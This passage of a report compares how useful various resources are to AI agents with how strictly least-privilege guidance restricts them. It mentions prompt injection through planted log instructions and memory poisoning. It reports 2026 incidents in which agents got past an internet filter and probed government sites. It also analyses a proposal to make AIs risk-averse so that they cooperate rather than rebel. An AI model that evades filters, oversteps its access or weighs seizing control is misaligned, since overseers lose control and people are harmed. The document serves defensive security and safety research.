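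Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. His earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raised five challenges to power-seeking theorems, and Tarsney wrote partly in response. Tarsney accepts that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions about goals and decisions, and he offers his own framework as more general, but he doesn't claim that it shows advanced AI to be catastrophically risky.

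None of this casts much doubt on a ranking of how useful resources are. In their examples of the billionaire and the bank robber, Gallow and Thorstad both assume that money is useful and deny only that people will do anything to get it. But two of Thorstad's arguments against Turner and colleagues do matter for a ranking.

One difficulty is how to count options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown position with Dreamland, a large network of harmless positions that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' counting implies that most goals favour entering it. Engineers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's positions are much alike, counting positions predicts little about its choices.

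Counting tasks has the same weakness. An operator who lists 40 kinds of GPU job and a single entry called "customer records" will make compute look more general than it is. Kreps's formula avoids this by weighting each task by its probability, which the operator then has to supply. Splitting one task into 40 leaves the total unchanged as long as the 40 probabilities add up to the original one.

The other argument is that shuffled goals are weak evidence about the agent at hand. Learning and upbringing make some values far more likely than others, so someone who would help an old lady across the road isn't just lucky not to rob her, even though one can write down values that would favour robbery. Likewise, money beats the login in two out of three versions of the three-task example, but an operator whose agent spends 60% of its time correcting records should choose the login.

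### An office assistant and a coding agent

The ranking of the resources therefore depends on the task distribution, and the two distributions below give quite different rankings. The shares are illustrative, not measurements. Each task is worth the same, and both agents already have a connection.

| Office assistant's task | Share | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer messages or arrange meetings through the company's accounts | 45% | Credentials |
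| Follow up on something agreed in an earlier session | 20% | Credentials and memory |
| Get a colleague or client to agree to something | 15% | Credentials and human relationships |
| Summarise an attached document | 12% | Nothing |
| Buy something, such as a train ticket | 8% | Money |

| Coding agent's task | Share | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in code on its own machine | 30% | Nothing |
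| Run a very long test or train a small model | 25% | Compute, or money to rent it |
| Submit a change to the company's shared code | 20% | Credentials |
| Resume work from an earlier session | 15% | Memory |
| Get a reviewer to approve an urgent change | 10% | Credentials and human relationships |

The table shows the share of tasks each agent can do as the operator adds resources one at a time, always picking the one that adds the most at that point.

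| Step | Office assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start, with a connection | 12% | 30% |
| 1 | Credentials: 57% | Compute or money: 55% |
| 2 | Memory: 77% | Credentials: 75% |
| 3 | Human relationships: 92% | Memory: 90% |
| 4 | Money: 100% | Human relationships: 100% |
| 5 | Compute: no change | The other of compute and money: no change |

Money ranks just after the connection in the general order but second from last for the office assistant, which works mostly in the company's accounts and rarely buys anything. For the coding agent, compute and money are substitutes, so once it has one, the other adds nothing.

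The connection is also worth different amounts to the two agents. A fully equipped office assistant that went offline could only summarise documents, so it would lose 88 points. A coding agent with GPUs on its own machine would lose 30, the same as it would lose without its credentials, because the tasks that need a connection are the same ones that need a login.

Some of these positions would change easily. If the office assistant made purchases more often than it sought someone's agreement, money would rank above human relationships. If one agreement from a client were worth ten routine messages, human relationships would rank above memory for the assistant, even though only 15% of its tasks need them.

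## Which of these resources safety practitioners restrict most

The two agents above received resources in order of usefulness. Security specialists advise operators to start an agent with almost no resources and add only what the current task needs, a rule they call least privilege.

### Least privilege in agent guidance

Operators who apply least privilege deliberately remove option value from an agent, for example by giving it a ten-minute token for each request instead of permanent keys.

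The fullest official guidance for agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with the narrowest permissions its task allows. They also recommend that its credentials expire when the job ends and that a central system check every request as it arrives.

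The agencies illustrate the reason with a hypothetical company whose purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all the agent's permissions, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

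Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). An agent's authority should last for a limited time or a single session, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. The agency also prefers limits that software enforces, because blocking a tool is more reliable than telling the agent not to use it.

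OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, has published a top ten for agents. According to the security company Aikido, the list introduces a related principle, least agency, under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. For example, if two agents hold the same login but only one must ask before each change, they have the same privilege, but the one that may act alone has more agency.

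### How five sets of rules treat each resource

If everyone applied least privilege equally to everything, no resource would be more restricted than another. In practice the rules are specific about some resources and silent about others. The table below compares five sets of rules:

- the six agencies' guidance;
- IMDA's framework;
- IMDA's separate advice on OpenClaw, which works through chat apps, as the framework summarises it;
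- the default settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which the framework also describes;
- the advice of security professionals in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*.

The table has no column for OWASP's list because that list ranks attacks rather than settings. It also has no column for OpenClaw's defaults, because IMDA calls them permissive without describing the default for each resource.

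Each entry gives the main treatment of the resource. "Blocked" scores 4 points, "narrowed" 3, "approval" 2, "logged" 1 and "not mentioned" 0. Narrowing scores more than approval because it removes some of the agent's options, while approval lets the agent use them if someone else allows it.

| Resource | Australian Signals Directorate and allies | IMDA | IMDA on OpenClaw | CodeBuddy defaults | IT Brew | Points |
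|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Not mentioned | Narrowed | 12 |
| Network access | Approval | Narrowed | Not mentioned | Approval | Narrowed | 10 |
| Money | Not mentioned | Approval | Blocked | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 6 |
| Compute | Narrowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Approval | Logged | 6 |
| Human relationships | Not mentioned | Approval | Narrowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 5 |
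| Persistent memory | Logged | Narrowed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 4 |

Several entries are judgement calls. The six agencies include payments in their scenarios but not in their recommendations, so money counts as not mentioned for them. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw out of the box in systems that handle financial transactions, which counts as blocking money. CodeBuddy asks before it runs a command on the user's machine, which is the closest it comes to limiting compute.

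The entries for relationships cover messages rather than trust. IMDA lists sending communications as an irreversible action that should require human approval, and it recommends restricting OpenClaw's access to messaging channels.

CodeBuddy's blank entry for credentials is a little surprising, because CodeBuddy reads files without asking by default and could presumably read a password saved in a project folder. Tencent suggests stricter settings for projects that contain secrets, but the user has to choose them.

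### Nine pairs out of fifteen

For an agent with unknown tasks, network access ranked highest in option value, followed by money, credentials, memory, relationships and compute. In nine of the 15 possible pairs, the more useful resource is also the more restricted. In five pairs it is the less restricted, and money and compute, the remaining pair, are restricted equally.

That is weak agreement, since two unrelated orders would agree on seven or eight pairs on average and on at least nine 36% of the time.

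The result also depends on the scoring. If approval scored 3 and narrowing 2, the orders would agree on 11 pairs, and a random order would do at least as well 14% of the time. Without the OpenClaw column, they would agree on nine again, but money would fall from joint third to joint last. Credentials and network access rank in the top two in all of these versions.

| Resource | Place by option value | Place by strictness |
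|---|---|---|
| Network access | 1 | 2 |
| Money | 2 | Joint 3 |
| Credentials | 3 | 1 |
| Persistent memory | 4 | 6 |
| Human relationships | 5 | 5 |
| Compute | 6 | Joint 3 |

Compute shows the largest mismatch between option value and restriction. It came last in option value because an agent with money can rent it. The six agencies limit it because they worry about attacks that make an agent waste computing time until the system stops working, and about faults that leave agents handing the same job back and forth. Neither concern has much to do with what an agent could achieve with spare GPU-hours.

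Safety practitioners restrict memory less than its rank suggests. The six agencies recommend monitoring what an agent does with its memory, and IMDA recommends limiting the memory that agents share, but the other three sets of rules include no controls on memory. This may be partly because an agent's notes usually look harmless when it writes them. The 70,000 messages and files on the July message board suggest that shared notes deserve more attention.

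Relationships rank fifth in both orders, so by this count they are not under-restricted. But all their points come from rules about messages. None of the five sets of rules limits how much a customer may rely on an agent or how hard an agent may press a person to agree.

Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain systems for verifying data, gives its internal agents as much company information as possible. Its agent for talking to outsiders has a separate memory containing only selected information. For now, employees also check outsiders' messages before that agent sees them.

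### Other explanations for the pattern

Ease of removal explains the order of restriction better than option value does. In the earlier scores, credentials, network access and compute were easy for an operator to take away, while money, memory and relationships were harder. If ease of removal decides strictness, practitioners should restrict each of the first three more than each of the last three. That holds for eight of the nine pairs, and the ninth, compute and money, is a tie. Option value correctly predicts only five of the nine.

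A random order would do as well as eight out of nine about one time in ten, and both sets of scores involve judgement, so this isn't proof. A plausible explanation is that security staff write rules that software can enforce. A firewall can quickly block a connection, for example, but no software setting can withdraw a customer's goodwill.

Attackers' habits explain the top of the order but not the bottom. OWASP links its entry on identity and privilege abuse to leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope. Astrix, a security company, says three of OWASP's top four risks concern identities, tools and delegated trust. Astrix has a commercial interest in that reading, but the Drift and Klue thefts support it.

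Attackers' interest does not easily explain why practitioners restrict memory least. OWASP gives memory its own entry in its agentic AI top 10, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes the threat as planting false knowledge that can affect later sessions and other agents. Controls for memory may be less mature. The six agencies acknowledge gaps in security tools for agents and say that the relevant standards are still immature.

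Money may get so little attention because the law already covers its misuse and because banks, card networks and wallet companies have their own checks, so a cyber security agency can leave payments to them. But using a stolen login is also a crime in many countries, and credentials still have the strictest rules.

The order also depends on the choice of documents. Most of these rules come from people who protect computer systems, and a payments company would rank the resources differently. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against that authorisation and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees the bank details.

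### What the laboratories cut after the 2026 incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training, evaluation and inference (running a trained model) with tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training, while Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

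These measures removed whole activities rather than single resources. A model without tools can't spend money, use a login or open a connection, so OpenAI's pause covered almost everything in the ranking at once. The reported triggers all involved network access, which has the most option value but is also among the easiest resources to switch off, so the laboratories' choices don't settle which explanation is right.

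After its own July incident, the AI Security Institute tightened its internet rules, a narrower remedy that lets evaluations continue. A laboratory that halts evaluations learns less about what its models can do.

### Guidance and practice

The advice on credentials is the clearest part of the guidance, but many organisations haven't followed it. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* cites a survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States. The survey found that non-human identities, the accounts and keys that belong to software, outnumbered employees in 83% of organisations, but only 21% had controls to govern them.

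The 21% figure comes from a survey by JumpCloud, which sells identity management, and one of its managers wrote the article. The category also includes ordinary programs, so the figure isn't specific to agents.

The same survey found that a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. Some may have replaced review with technical limits, but others may have stopped reviewing.

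Officials also disagree about human review. At an October discussion in Washington, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said he would not give an agent his own privileges (MeriTalk, 2026). He doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets could keep a person involved at every step, and he preferred restricted access with continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop.

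Review also depends on how carefully the reviewer checks each request. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A reviewer who approves everything in two seconds may not be reading the requests. But a low rejection rate alone could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, loosened its limits on coding agents in stages. From October 2025 it allowed them only for its own staff and on lower-risk systems, without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for them. During that phase it built central logging and tested its safeguards. It then began to let other agencies use the agents and to allow connections to approved tools, and it let users run some commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without asking each time.

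### What restriction costs

Requiring approval prevents some errors but takes up people's time. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is a useful case because its job is urgent. It uses tools and production systems to do site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), two of its engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describe what they learned from a year in production.

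Microsoft uses narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for changes, but Mehta and Agarwal call restriction "only half the answer". An agent that diagnoses a fault needs the authority to fix it. If a person must approve every meaningful action, they argue, that person is still running the system through a different interface.

Suppose an agent repairs a fault in 12 one-minute steps, and an engineer takes five minutes to answer each approval request. If every step needs approval, the repair takes 72 minutes instead of 12. If only two risky steps need it, the repair takes 22. With 50 faults a day, requiring approval at every step produces 600 requests, which would take an engineer five hours to review at 30 seconds each. Requiring it only for the risky steps produces 100 requests, which would take 50 minutes.

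Mehta and Agarwal reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. For other actions, they move control out of the model and into the software that runs it, because a prompt can't guarantee behaviour and an agent may be able to get around any control it can reach. They assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions in a log file.

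Sorting tasks by risk is another way to reduce the burden. Dayos, a company that automates office software, scored each type of IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Act once the user confirms |
| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
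| 10% | Changing permissions | Nothing |

Engineers would approve 300 of every 1,000 requests and handle 100 themselves. Dayos also has a reviewer check a sample of the automated requests every two weeks. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that figure doesn't measure how often the system was wrong.

The last row fits the strictness order, since an agent would gain more credentials by changing permissions. But the same agent resets passwords without an engineer, which is safe only if the new password goes to the right person.

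### Training agents to want less

Another approach changes how much an agent values resources instead of restricting its access to them. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar or GPU-hour matters less to them than the last. They might still care about something else, such as following instructions. The aim is for an AI that ends up with goals its developers didn't intend to prefer a small, likely payment to a risky attempt to seize control.

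The proposal uses this formula for the value of wealth w in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With α = 0.01, the first $100 is worth 0.63, the second 0.23 and the third 0.09, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. An AI with this α would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose the AI believes that a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it almost unlimited wealth, and that failure would leave it with nothing. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. If it cooperates, it expects people to keep a promise to pay it x dollars with a probability of 51%. The payment has to satisfy

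0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which holds once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Spread over time at a 10% annual discount rate, that is roughly 10 cents a day. By contrast, an AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half of everything it could seize.

Extreme risk aversion can make an AI prefer a small, likely theft to cooperation. Suppose the AI could either cooperate for $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, stealing is worth 0.09 and cooperating is worth 0.5, so it cooperates. With α above about 0.07, it would rather steal. A much lower α requires larger payments. At α = 0.000001, the necessary offer is about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which *Risk-Averse AIs* describes as affordable for a highly capable AI.

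No payment works if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. If it thinks rebellion has a 95% chance of succeeding and the promise has a 90% chance of being kept, even an infinite payment is worth only 0.9 to it, compared with 0.95 for rebelling. The proposal therefore suits AIs that have a real chance of failing, which extremely powerful ones might not have.

In Kreps's formula, least privilege removes options from the menu, while this training lowers the value of options that bring in more resources. The training also requires people to give AI systems money, which the agents could spend as they liked after some vetting. An operator who follows least privilege would withhold that money.

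The training would probably do little to prevent many of the incidents in earlier sections. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was looking for figures for its research task, not money. An agent that values money less can still delete a database by mistake or follow an attacker's planted instructions. Least privilege limits the damage in both cases, whatever the agent values.

*Risk-Averse AIs* presents the training as an addition to other defences. It sketches possible methods but acknowledges that current training is imprecise, so developers could at best approximate the formula. It recommends that AI companies start by measuring how risk-averse their present models are and testing ways to change that.
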